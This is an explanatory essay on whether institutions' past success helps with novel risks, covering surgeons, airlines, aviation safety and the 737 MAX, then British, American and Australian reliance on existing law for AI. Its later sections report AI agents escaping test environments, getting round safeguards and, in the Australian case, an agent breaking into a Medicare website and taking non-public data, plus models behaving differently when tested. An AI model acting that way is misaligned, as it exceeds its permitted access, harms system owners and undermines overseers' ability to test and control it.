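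Bennett and Snyder then looked at liver transplants in the United States from 1989 to 2011. With the standard method, transplant centres seemed to learn from their patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as in random data. So they used a simpler method to test whether a death within a day of one transplant changed the next patient's risk of dying at the same centre. In 111,619 operations, the risk if anything rose, from about 1 per cent to nearly 2, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 per cent.

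The simpler method can detect learning. When Bennett and Snyder created data in which each recent failure cut the risk by one percentage point, the method recovered that figure on average. But it covers only the next few operations, so it would miss a hospital that spent six months investigating a death and then changed its procedures. Most regulators learn at about that speed. The transplant data are therefore good evidence against quick learning from failure but weak evidence about slow learning. Bennett and Snyder say that organisations may still learn from failure.

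### Surgeons who learned from success

A study of heart surgeons reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the research on rockets. *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) followed 71 Massachusetts surgeons for ten years as they learned to do bypass operations on a beating heart. In 6,516 operations, about 3 per cent of patients died in hospital.

KC and colleagues found that surgeons improved with their own successes. They estimate that 100 more successful operations roughly halved the odds that a patient would die. Surgeons' results got worse after their own failures but better after failures by colleagues at the same hospital. KC and colleagues suggest that people blame their own failures on bad luck or a difficult case, and other people's on mistakes they can avoid themselves.

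The study uses the running counts that Bennett and Snyder criticise for making successes look harmful and failures look helpful. The results for surgeons' own successes and failures went the other way, so this error is unlikely to have produced the main finding, although the tests of significance remain doubtful. Even by those tests, the apparent benefit of colleagues' failures was only weakly significant. Surgeons with more deaths may also have been treating sicker patients. KC and colleagues found no link between a surgeon's earlier failures and the measured risk of later patients, but they admit that they couldn't measure everything.

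Success also seemed to help surgeons learn from failure. In one version of the analysis, each earlier success reduced the harm that a failure did to later results, and after about 276 successes a failure began to help. That is three times as many operations as the average surgeon in the study did. *Giving up learning from failures?* (Lee and Park, 2024), a larger study of 307 surgeons in California, found that surgeons learned from their own failures up to a point and then stopped. Those who thought themselves better able to learn kept doing so for longer.

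Both studies count against the idea that success generally makes people worse at what they do. But neither covers novel risks, because each follows people who repeat one kind of operation.

### Airlines and truckers after deregulation

Until 1978 the American government decided which airlines could fly where and what they could charge, and until 1980 it controlled the trucking industry in much the same way. Deregulation changed the problem both industries faced, because companies suddenly had to compete on price. *The Paradox of Success* (Audia, Locke and Smith, 2000) studied 25 airlines and 125 trucking companies over the five years before and the five years after deregulation.

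One study of airlines and trucking companies measured past success by how far a company's profit per dollar of sales exceeded the industry median before deregulation. It measured persistence by how little the company's operations changed afterwards, using ratios such as marketing costs per mile and the average length of a truck's journey. More successful companies persisted more, and the link was strong among airlines but modest among trucking companies. Companies that persisted more also tended to have a larger fall in profits, though in trucking this link was only borderline significant.

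The evidence that persistence lowered profits is weaker than the evidence that success led to persistence. Unusually profitable companies tend to slip back towards the average whatever they do, and the analysis did not allow for this. The sample also left out companies that went out of business. If rigid companies went bankrupt most often, the study understates the harm. But if rich companies could survive being rigid while poor ones could not, the link between success and rigidity partly reflects which companies survived to be studied.

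Audia and colleagues also measured how far companies fell, not who came out ahead, but their published correlations allow a rough comparison of where companies ended up. An airline that had been 10 percentage points more profitable than its rivals before deregulation was still about 2 points ahead afterwards, on average, and a trucking company kept a little over half of its lead. With 25 airlines, a 2-point lead could easily be chance, but there is no sign in these figures that successful companies ended up worse than unsuccessful ones. Past success stopped being much of an advantage, at least for airlines, which is a weaker conclusion than the paper's title suggests.

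Real companies differ in many ways besides their past profits, so Audia and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 168 business students to run an imaginary mobile phone company for 13 simulated years. At the start they gave a randomly chosen group detailed tips for gaining high market share, and gave others fewer tips or almost none. After eight years the game's government deregulated the industry, growth slowed, and spending heavily on advertising and sales staff stopped paying off. The students who had done best kept increasing that spending more than the others, and those who persisted suffered larger falls in profit.

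Successful students were more confident in the old strategy and set themselves higher goals. They bought about as much information as the other students, but less of it from industry executives who had criticised the company's decisions. Students were assigned to groups at random, which rules out the explanation that the successful ones were more stubborn to begin with. But the successful students had also received more advice from the experimenter about what worked, so some may have persisted because they trusted the advice, not because they had succeeded. The result may still apply to officials who inherit a trusted rulebook, since they are in a similar position.

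### Why flying stayed safe

Airlines may have struggled with competition, but flying became much safer over the same decades. American passenger airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. This suggests that a clean record does not always make organisations less vigilant.

One reason success did not make aviation worse is that the industry collects reports of near misses. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board, after its crew misunderstood what an air traffic controller had cleared them to do. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided crashing after the same misunderstanding. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. In 1976 the US government set up a confidential reporting system for the whole industry. The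 FAA, the aviation regulator, pays for it, but NASA runs it so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives penalties for people who promptly report an unintentional violation.

Accident investigators are also separate from regulators. The National Transportation Safety Board has been independent of the rest of the government since 1975 and can criticise the FAA as freely as it criticises airlines. An investigator who worked for the agency that wrote the rules would have a reason to blame the pilot instead of the rules.

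The number of flights also helps. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, many in nearly identical aircraft, so even a rare fault soon appears somewhere. Desai told the University of Colorado Denver that older airlines, which have had more accidents to learn from, have fewer of them now. Some research on this question relied on counts of accidents and years of operation, and Bennett and Snyder found that such counts also make organisations appear to learn when they have not. The industry's long improvement is stronger evidence, although better engines and navigation explain part of it.

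These arrangements don't work by themselves. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that existing records showed thousands of close encounters between helicopters and airliners near that airport in the previous few years, but nobody had acted on them in time.

### The 737 MAX

With Boeing's 737 MAX, the industry relied on its record for something new, and two of the aircraft crashed. The first crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and the second in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, flight-control software responded to a wrong reading from a single sensor by repeatedly pushing the aircraft's nose down.

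The FAA has let manufacturers' own engineers do some of its certification work for decades, partly because it can't employ enough experts in every technology. In 2005 it created a scheme that lets a company choose and manage those engineers itself. Boeing's engineers did much of the certification work on MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, and key FAA officials did not know how much more powerful Boeing had made the software during development.

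The FAA also approved the MAX as a new version of the 737, which it had first certified in 1967. Pilots who already flew the older model needed only a short computer-based course that did not mention the MAX's new software. Fifty years of experience with the 737 provided good evidence about most of the aeroplane, but none of those earlier flights had used that software. Delegation had also worked well enough on earlier aircraft to seem safe, although cost and pressure from industry and Congress would have encouraged it anyway.

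After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that as many as fifteen more could follow over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It reminded pilots how to respond and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

Regulators then grounded the MAX around the world, and in 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's supervision of delegated work. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight. Downer notes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that the accident would probably have killed someone if the seats beside the panel had been occupied.

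### Can other industries copy aviation?

John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, doubts that aviation's success tells us much about other dangerous technologies. In *Rational Accidents* (2024), he argues that the practices that keep jetliners safe work much less well elsewhere than people believe.

Downer's argument starts from the difficulty of proving that an aircraft is reliable enough. Regulators expect a catastrophic failure of an aircraft's systems to be about as rare as one in a billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, showing this through testing would take three billion hours without a failure, and a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years. In an earlier paper, Downer argued that reliability calculations for a new airframe therefore can't work in principle, even though they turn out to be accurate in practice.

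Downer's explanation is that manufacturers change their designs slowly. A new jetliner resembles the last one, which has flown millions of hours, and engineers have spent decades finding and fixing the faults that caused earlier crashes. Most of the knowledge about the new aircraft's reliability comes from the old ones, even though the calculation seems to predict it. This fits the MAX, whose problems came from one of its new features.

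Nuclear power has no such history. The world has only a few hundred commercial reactors, of many designs, and no society would accept dozens of meltdowns in order to learn from them. If Downer is right, a nuclear regulator that uses the same kind of calculation as an aviation regulator is more confident in the result than nuclear power's record justifies.

However, nuclear engineers can test pumps and valves separately, and they can learn from events that stop short of a meltdown, as French regulators did after the flood at Blayais. Downer accepts part of this. In a review of *Close Calls*, Carl Macrae's book about how airlines use near misses, he agreed that operating theatres and reactor control rooms could learn from theirs in a similar way. Other industries can therefore adopt aviation's habit of studying near misses, even if they can't match its accuracy in predicting rare failures.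 But near misses reveal only the kinds of accident that have nearly happened, so a plant with excellent reports of stuck valves may still have none about a tsunami.

### When success carries over

These studies suggest that a good record helps with a later problem under some conditions and hurts under others. Frequent feedback can expose a decline quickly, but someone has to collect the results and look for patterns. An airline that logs 100 minor incidents a month will notice within a month or two if the number doubles, whereas a port that has never had a wreck can't detect a decline this way. Liver transplant centres had frequent feedback, but Bennett and Snyder found no sign that they learned from it quickly.

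Losses also have to be small enough for an institution to survive them and try again. When a surgeon fails, one family suffers a tragedy, but the hospital can still study what went wrong. However, people learn less from small failures. KC and colleagues note that larger failures taught organisations more in the launch industry, and according to strategy+business, those organisations were poor at learning from near misses. Aviation addresses this by giving people a reason to report small events and paying others to read the reports.

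For past success to help, the new problem must also resemble the old one in the respects that matter. Audia and colleagues point out that sticking with a proven strategy usually works while conditions stay the same, and the Massachusetts surgeons improved by repeating one operation. A novel risk, by definition, differs from earlier ones in at least some respects that matter. Officials may not notice the difference, because a new danger often arrives as part of something familiar, as the MAX's software did. General strengths can still carry over, such as skilled investigators, trusted ways to report problems, and the authority to stop work.

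Independent checks make the other conditions less fragile, because somebody without a stake in the record examines it. The successful students in Audia and colleagues' experiment avoided their critics, and the Massachusetts surgeons seemed to learn more from colleagues' failures than from their own. People with the best records may therefore be badly placed to judge those records. A check also has to come in time and have some force. The National Transportation Safety Board can only make recommendations, which the FAA may reject. Indonesia's investigators had published only a preliminary report on the first MAX crash when the second aircraft took off.

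## Why do many governments expect to absorb advanced AI?

Britain and the United States have mostly governed AI through existing laws and regulators instead of new AI-specific rules. They expect to absorb the technology this way, adapting to it through their current institutions without serious lasting harm. Ministers and officials in both countries have publicly given reasons for expecting this, only some of which depend on past success at managing technological change.

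### Britain waits for an agreement

In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published the white paper *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which asked existing regulators to apply five principles covering safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and people's ability to challenge a decision. The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to require regulators to take account of them later, unless monitoring showed that the voluntary approach worked. They planned a central team to look for gaps and ruled out a new AI regulator. The same year, the government founded what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, often before companies release them.

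The Labour government that took office in 2024 kept this approach. In February 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, defended it to MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, telling them that a company has the same legal duties whether it uses AI or an older statistical method (transcript in *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). When Baroness Chakrabarti asked which regulators could block a dangerous AI system before release, he could point only to the conditions that a 2025 data law sets for automated decisions. In other areas, regulators mostly check afterwards whether companies have obeyed the law.

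By the autumn the government sounded less sure. In September a spokesperson said, "We should not assume that the existing framework will always be sufficient" (Business Quarter, *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, 2026). In October ministers proposed a clause in a cyber security bill that would let them inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, 2026). Yet on 20 November the government replied to a parliamentary call for a general AI law by stressing the role of existing specialist regulators.

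Ten days later Andy Burnham, the prime minister, read a letter from the AI Security Institute aloud to a committee of senior MPs, in an exchange published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). The institute was very unsure but believed that, if current trends continued, AI might improve faster than people's "ability to oversee and control" it. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree common safeguards by November 2027, during Britain's presidency of the group. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he indicated that this should come before a British AI law, for which the government has set no timetable.

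Burnham's position shows that a government can keep relying on existing law without much confidence in that approach. American and Chinese companies build most of the advanced models, and British law barely reaches them, so Britain has reason to seek an agreement first whether or not its own regulators are competent.

### America rules out a new regulator

In January 2025 President Donald Trump dropped his predecessor's policy on AI safety and made American "dominance" in AI the aim of federal policy. In December 2025 he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. That order laid the groundwork for proposals to Congress in March 2026, as *The White House's March 2026 AI Framework* describes.

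The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) advised Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It favored relying on existing regulators that know their own sectors and on standards written by industry. It also recommended that Congress override state laws that place undue burdens on AI. States could still enforce their general laws against fraud and for the protection of children, but they could not regulate AI development. The framework is not binding (Holland & Knight, 2026).

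If Congress followed this advice, it would leave a gap in oversight. Federal sector regulators deal with particular uses of AI, such as medical devices or aircraft, but none of them supervises what an AI company does before it has a product to sell, and states could not step in. The White House did ask that national security agencies be able to understand the most advanced models and plan for the dangers, and in September 2026 it signed an accord with leading companies, but its commitments are voluntary. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" but did not change its legal definition, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.

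### Who disagrees?

The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. The law bans some uses of AI, sets rules for risky ones such as hiring, and requires companies that build the most capable general models to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. According to the Chinese news site ifeng, China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

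A parliamentary committee has pressed British ministers to do the same. In September 2026, MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI law and a single AI regulator in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), which found the present law "patchy and confused". Alex Sobel, who chairs the committee, said that no country had an approach fit for purpose. OpenAI has also backed binding British rules for the few developers of the most capable models, including itself.

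### Which reasons rest on past success?

The table sorts the reasons that British and American officials have given.

| Reason for relying on existing law | Who gave it | Does it rest on past success? |
|---|---|---|
| People have coped with new technology before | British ministers, 2023 and 2026 | Yes |
| Existing regulators have the skill | Both governments | Partly |
| Existing laws already apply to AI | British minister, 2026 | No |
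| It is too early to write good rules | British ministers, 2023 | No |
| New rules would slow innovation and growth | Both governments | No |
| The country must stay ahead of its rivals | Both governments | No |
| Countries should agree common rules first | Burnham, 2026 | No |

Michelle Donelan, then the technology secretary, gave the first reason in her foreword to the white paper. She wrote that streaming services, satnavs and smartphones, which use AI, "all carried risks at one time or another" but now benefit people enormously. That is a fair point about consumer technology, but its record is the wrong comparison if the worry is software that can break into computer networks.

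In the February 2026 hearing, Chakrabarti compared AI with medicines, which companies can't sell in Britain without approval. The minister answered that AI was "much more similar to, say, the internet". The choice matters because treating AI like a medicine means checking it before release, while treating it like the internet mostly means waiting for harm. He argued that AI, like statistics, is a general-purpose tool, and at heart "an algorithmic method that is not novel". The MP Chi Onwurah replied that its impacts were new even if the method was not, and the minister agreed. He did not rely entirely on the internet comparison, since he also praised the AI Security Institute for testing models before release, which nobody did for the early internet. Asked whether Britain could handle the most advanced systems, he said he would never claim to be "deeply confident".

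The appeal to regulators' skill is harder to classify. Medical regulators do know more about medicine than a new AI agency would, whatever their record. But skill also creates a competency trap. A regulator that is good at its own sector will look for AI problems there, and dangers that belong to no sector may get no attention. In 2023 a Commons committee asked for a review of the gaps in British law on AI. Almost three years later the minister said he had not "seen a single look" of that kind across the economy. He preferred to start from harms that people were already suffering, and had found one gap that way, in the rules on chatbots. He also welcomed what he saw as a shift in international meetings from "abstract, very long-term questions" to current risks. Nine months later the prime minister read out a letter about losing control of AI.

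The remaining reasons, good or bad, don't depend on a run of years without disaster. Someone who thinks AI is extremely dangerous could still argue that any rules written in 2023 would have been wrong by 2026, or that a rival's AI would be more dangerous than their own. So the argument about past success can't settle whether the existing-law approach is right. At most, a clean record makes the other reasons easier to accept, because giving up some safety for growth seems more worthwhile when no one is known to have been harmed.

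### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the case for adaptation in more detail than any government. Their April 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, calls AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. They expect it to transform society, but over decades and with people in control.

Many governments separate what AI can do from what people do with it. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides technological change into invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. A company invents a language model, somebody builds a code editor around it, and individuals use the editor to make simple apps. People reorganise their work around the technology only in the last stage. A leap in invention doesn't shorten the later stages by much, because they depend on how fast people can change their habits, contracts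 and training.

Electricity shows why the last stage can be so slow. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor gained little. They gained a lot by giving each machine its own motor and arranging the building to suit the work, but this change took about forty years because it required new buildings and differently trained workers and managers.

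Narayanan and Kapoor argue that dangerous uses spread even more slowly. A hospital or a power company won't hand important decisions to a system that hasn't proved reliable on less important ones, and regulators often forbid doing so. If an AI pursued an absurd goal, people would therefore notice while the stakes were low. Both expect people to have time to notice problems, and think much human work will become supervising AI.

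"AI as Normal Technology" advises governments to reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover. It opposes drastic measures, such as restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations. It argues that if AI is a normal technology, such measures do harm, because they leave society dependent on a few companies that can all fail, and deprive defenders of tools that attackers will get anyway.

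People who cite the essay in favour of doing nothing have misread it. In a companion guide of September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal where law professors recommend each other's work, had predicted that people would misinterpret the label, and noted that the argument does not extend to laws on harms AI is already causing. The simpler reading has still spread, for example to a course page at Aalborg University in Denmark, where students read that, on this view, "existing institutions are sufficient to maintain human control".

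### Trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky gave a more general defence of the same attitude in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He compared anticipation, in which a government tries to predict and prevent harms, with resilience, in which it keeps enough general capacity to cope with whatever happens and learns from it. He thought anticipation worked well for dangers that people understand. For the rest he preferred resilience, because a government that prepares for many imagined dangers will spend most of its money on ones that never come and have less left for any that do.

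He mainly objected to the demand that nobody try anything new until they can show it will do no harm. People find out what is safe largely by trying things, so this rule also blocks the discovery of safer methods. Suppose a new drug would save 1,000 lives a year and kill 10 people through a side effect. A regulator that waits five years to be sure prevents 50 deaths and allows 5,000. The 50 deaths would have been front-page news, but nobody can identify the 5,000 people the drug would have saved.

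Wildavsky's argument fits much of the evidence about institutions. South Korea's laboratories were resilient in his sense, and Britain's influenza strategy was anticipation based on a wrong guess. But the Korean laboratories cost money and had to be built before Covid-19 arrived. Relying on existing regulators is a strategy of resilience only if they have spare capacity. The British minister said in February 2026 that he worried about offenders automating faster than the regulators who pursue them, and that the government had set up a fund to help regulators keep up.

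The philosopher Robert Goodin objected in 1980, writing about nuclear power, that trial and error is suitable only when errors are small and people can recognise and correct them immediately. NASA saw the O-ring damage on the space shuttle and still flew. The danger in mortgage securities was hidden while house prices held up.

Speed matters because a fault can spread while people are working out what to do about it. Suppose regulators need two years to notice a fault in a technology and get it fixed, however fast its use is growing. If use doubles every ten years, about 15 per cent more people will be exposed by the time the fix arrives. If use doubles every six months, sixteen times as many will be.

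Wildavsky could answer that nobody knows in advance which errors will be unsurvivable, so a rule against risking them could forbid nearly anything. That is a serious objection to banning a technology because of a story about how it might go wrong, but a weaker objection to lighter requirements, such as a duty to report incidents, which make trial and error work better.

### Electricity, cars, the internet and social media

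Studies of surgeons, airlines and truckers suggest that past success carries over to a new problem when feedback is frequent and collected, losses are small enough to survive, the new problem resembles the old one, and there are independent checks. Not all of the technologies that governments and commentators usually compare with AI met these conditions.

| Technology | Feedback | Size of a single loss | Nearest earlier experience | Independent checks |
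|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Fires and shocks from the 1880s | Usually a person or a building | Gas lighting | Insurers backed a testing laboratory in Chicago from 1894 |
| Cars | Crashes every day, which police recorded | A few people | Carriages and railways | Few in the United States before a federal safety law in 1966 |
| The internet | Frequent attacks, though many victims kept quiet | Usually one organisation | The telephone network | An emergency response team from 1988, after a program crippled thousands of computers |
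| Social media | Harms that are hard to measure, with data that the companies hold | Disputed | Newspapers and broadcasting | Few before the 2020s |

Electricity is the best example for the optimists. Bad wiring caused fires quickly and visibly, and the insurers who paid for the damage had a strong reason to find the cause. Testers and safety codes appeared within about fifteen years of the first commercial power stations.

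Society adapted to cars, but many people died in the process. The US death rate fell from about 24 per 100 million miles driven in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966 and roughly 1.3 in recent years. Few technologies have a better record of improvement. But Congress did not pass the federal safety law until 58 years after Ford introduced the Model T, when crashes were killing around 50,000 Americans a year. A country can survive such a delay only because each crash does limited damage.

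Social media is the most recent of the four and the least reassuring. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006, but Parliament didn't pass Britain's Online Safety Act until 2023. By February 2026 the government had found that the act might not cover some AI chatbots, because their users talk only to the machine and it does not search the web. The minister who compared AI with the internet was therefore comparing it with a technology whose worst effects his department was still trying to regulate.

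The four comparisons show what made adaptation work when it worked, and we can look for the same things in AI. None of them can give the probability that AI will go well.

### How well does AI fit?

The comparison holds for many everyday uses. A bank that refuses loans unfairly breaks discrimination law whether it used AI or a clerk. The people harmed can complain, the regulator has seen unfair lending before, and a court can order the bank to stop. The minister is right that the technology makes little difference to the law in such cases. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people often don't know that AI had a part in a decision about them, so they can't complain and regulators lose that feedback.

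The companies that build advanced AI get feedback. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) says that over the summer of 2026 their own badly designed experiments led to cyberattacks on outside organisations, including Australia's Medicare and government websites in Australia and the United States. It also cites a report that the companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. In aviation, near misses on that scale would go to NASA, which would pass the lessons on to every airline. But in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any law requiring developers to report incidents.

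Good test results are also becoming harder to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio led for a large group of governments, noted that models had become more likely to tell a test from real use. Models may therefore behave differently when tested, a problem that ports did not have with reefs.

Everyone has survived the AI incidents so far, companies have disclosed errors, and people are now arguing about how to prevent them, so a believer in trial and error can fairly say that the system is working. But trial and error doesn't allow a second try when a developer publishes a dangerous *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and run. A car maker can recall cars with faulty brakes, but nobody can recall the model. If it turns out a year later to be good at helping people build weapons, people will already have copies.

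AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, pose risks that older methods such as linear regression do not. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported that agents had broken out of test environments, entered government systems and got round safeguards. British law can punish a person who breaks into a computer, but it is much less useful when a developer's software does so against instructions during an experiment in another country.

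Britain has independent checks on AI, and they are better than anything early car buyers had. But the AI Security Institute is not a regulator and can't require companies to show it their models. If it disagrees with a company about whether a model is safe, no public body has the power to halt the release.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest on speed, which is also where events in 2026 have tested it most. They are probably still right about most of the economy. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that they may be closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but objects that gradual early impacts do not make AI continuous with earlier technologies.

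The events of the summer give that objection some force. The models behind the attacks that MacCarthy and Beier describe had not been released to the public. Slow adoption by hospitals and factories gives no protection against something that happens inside a laboratory before a product exists. AI companies are also the quickest adopters of their own technology. Electric motors could not design better motors, but the AI Security Institute told Burnham that AI companies now use AI to build their next models, and that there is evidence this is speeding up development.

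Criminals don't wait for safety approval either. Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Some of the rise may come from victims getting better at recognising AI, but probably not all of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the attackers got in because outside systems had weak defences, which they recommend strengthening. Chips and slow experiments also limit how fast a laboratory can improve its own models, and the institute itself does not know how far the process will go. These are reasons to doubt a sudden loss of control, but people still don't have the decades to learn that they had with electricity.

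The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the dilemma this creates for governments. Evidence about the risks comes in slowly while the technology moves fast, so officials who act early may write useless rules, and officials who wait may be too late. The pace also makes it hard for public institutions to build the skills they need, and most of what companies do about the risks is still voluntary. Wildavsky would have recognised the risk of acting too early, but experience with electricity and cars gives no guidance on the risk of waiting too long. Burnham's target of November 2027 would be quick for an international agreement, and he has acknowledged that governments may have to begin before then.

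## What happened in Australia after it chose to rely on existing law?

In December 2025 the Australian government dropped a proposal for new AI rules and said it would rely on existing law, the same choice Britain and the United States made. Six months later an AI agent broke into a government website, and in November 2026 the government promised a dedicated AI regulator. This was not a simple case of a government trusting its institutions until an accident proved it wrong, because ministers had not justified their choice by pointing to a good record, and they began to change course before they knew about the break-in.

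### Why the government dropped its guardrails

In September 2024, the government proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, according to the law firm Maddocks. Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails* described them as enforceable standards for organisations throughout the AI supply chain. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan*, which ministers released on 2 December 2025, left out the guardrails.

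The government's main reason was that Australia "has strong existing, largely technology-neutral legal frameworks" that can apply to AI. A technology-neutral law bans an act, such as misleading a customer, regardless of the tool used. The government also argued that regulators know their own sectors best and that its approach would be flexible and give businesses confidence to adopt AI.

The Australian government did not argue from past success with new technologies, whereas the British white paper of 2023 had pointed to satnavs and smartphones. It called its legal frameworks "robust" and cited as evidence a Treasury review, which found that Australians have the same consumer protections for AI products as for other goods. That finding concerns only consumer law, so it provides little evidence about dangers that do not involve a customer and a seller.

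In the plan, the government said it expected AI to "create new and unknown threats" to national security, but that existing processes would continue to guide its response to major AI incidents. It promised to consider how AI fitted into its general framework for managing crises, and to set up an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators.

Money probably explains the policy change better than overconfidence. Companies had announced data centres that could bring in more than A$100 billion, and the law firm MinterEllison's *Australia introduces a national AI plan* described the light-touch approach as "seemingly designed to accelerate investment and innovation". Regulatory capture is a less convincing explanation, because the government refused to give AI companies the copyright exception they wanted for training their models.

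Critics objected at once. Three legal scholars, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), in *Australia's national AI plan has just been released*, called the decision "a major reversal". Experts quoted in IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* warned that existing law left organisations exposed when they automated high-stakes decisions, while supporters praised the focus on innovation. The critics were right that the law had gaps, but a different gap mattered in 2026. The agent that broke into the government website was an unreleased model that an American company was running internally. It was making no decisions about Australians, so rules for high-risk uses in Australia might not have covered it.

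### The breach

Services Australia runs Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. In November 2026 the government gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from them.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried to get non-public data from a national health statistics agency and failed. It then tried a public Medicare statistics website and found it could make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. It read some of the site's internal files, took some non-public data, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent saw patients' records.

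| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent broke into the website | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach after going back over billions of runs of its agents | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, on a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
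| 15 September | Staff confirmed that the website had a security flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | By about this date, the prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute knew | 92 |
| 10 November | The government announced the regulator | 144 |

*OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, travelled to California in early September to meet OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other technology leaders about working together. OpenAI had recorded the data breach weeks earlier, but Australia had not yet heard of it through any official channel.

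In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the breach and its handling of it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that OpenAI had by then confirmed that its agents had accessed data in at least five federal and state government websites.

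### What existing law did not cover

No Australian rule required OpenAI to promptly report that its own agent had broken into someone else's system. Recent laws require firms to disclose an intrusion within 72 hours, and experts suggested a similar duty for AI companies, according to the Reuters report *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026). If OpenAI had faced a 72-hour deadline from 12 August, Australia would have been told by 15 August, 26 days sooner than it was. That would still have been 57 days after the breach, because a deadline starts only when the company notices.

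It was also unclear whether anyone had committed a crime. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said "we would prosecute humans who did such hacking". But hacking laws generally assume that a person intended to gain access, and OpenAI said it had not intended the breach. When reporters asked Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) also reported that the legal position was unclear.

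This is a problem for the plan's main argument, because a law can apply to any tool a burglar uses and still assume that someone committed the burglary. The changes the government agreed to consider include a "failure to prevent" offence, which would make a company liable if its model did harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop.

The breach showed less about the danger of advanced AI itself. Kwon described it as "not super-sophisticated", and a human hacker could presumably have found the weakness, which was in an ordinary website. Albanese called the direct effects "minor" but said the same thing could be more serious elsewhere. The breach also did not show that existing law fails at everyday problems such as an unfair loan decision or a faulty product.

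### Good at ordinary attacks

Services Australia's security staff missed OpenAI's email for a day and a half. They then did the familiar part of the job competently, testing whether the flaw was real, working on it overnight and strengthening the site's defences. But for several more days, the officials responsible for national cyber security and AI safety did not know that an AI company's agent had broken into a government system by itself.

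The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review of what had gone wrong. Its *Rapid review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI-driven cyber incident* concluded that the government's procedures were well designed and tested for malicious attacks, but "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Because staff were unsure whether the incident was new, nobody considered its wider implications early.

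This closely resembles the competency trap. Security teams know how to handle a flaw in a website, and OpenAI's email encouraged them to see the incident that way by describing a "security vulnerability". The review shows that the procedures were narrow, but it can't show that a worse record against ordinary hackers would have made them broader. Officials also had little time to prepare, since this was the first such incident in Australia.

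### A policy that was already changing

In April 2026 the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* still presented the December plan as the basis of government policy. But in July the government created an Office of AI to oversee the design of national AI standards. Reuters reported that ministers had been taking a tougher tone on regulation even before the breach, and were preparing AI-specific laws for 2027. PM&C's *Terms of Reference* for the rapid review, released on 24 September, described the standards as already in development.

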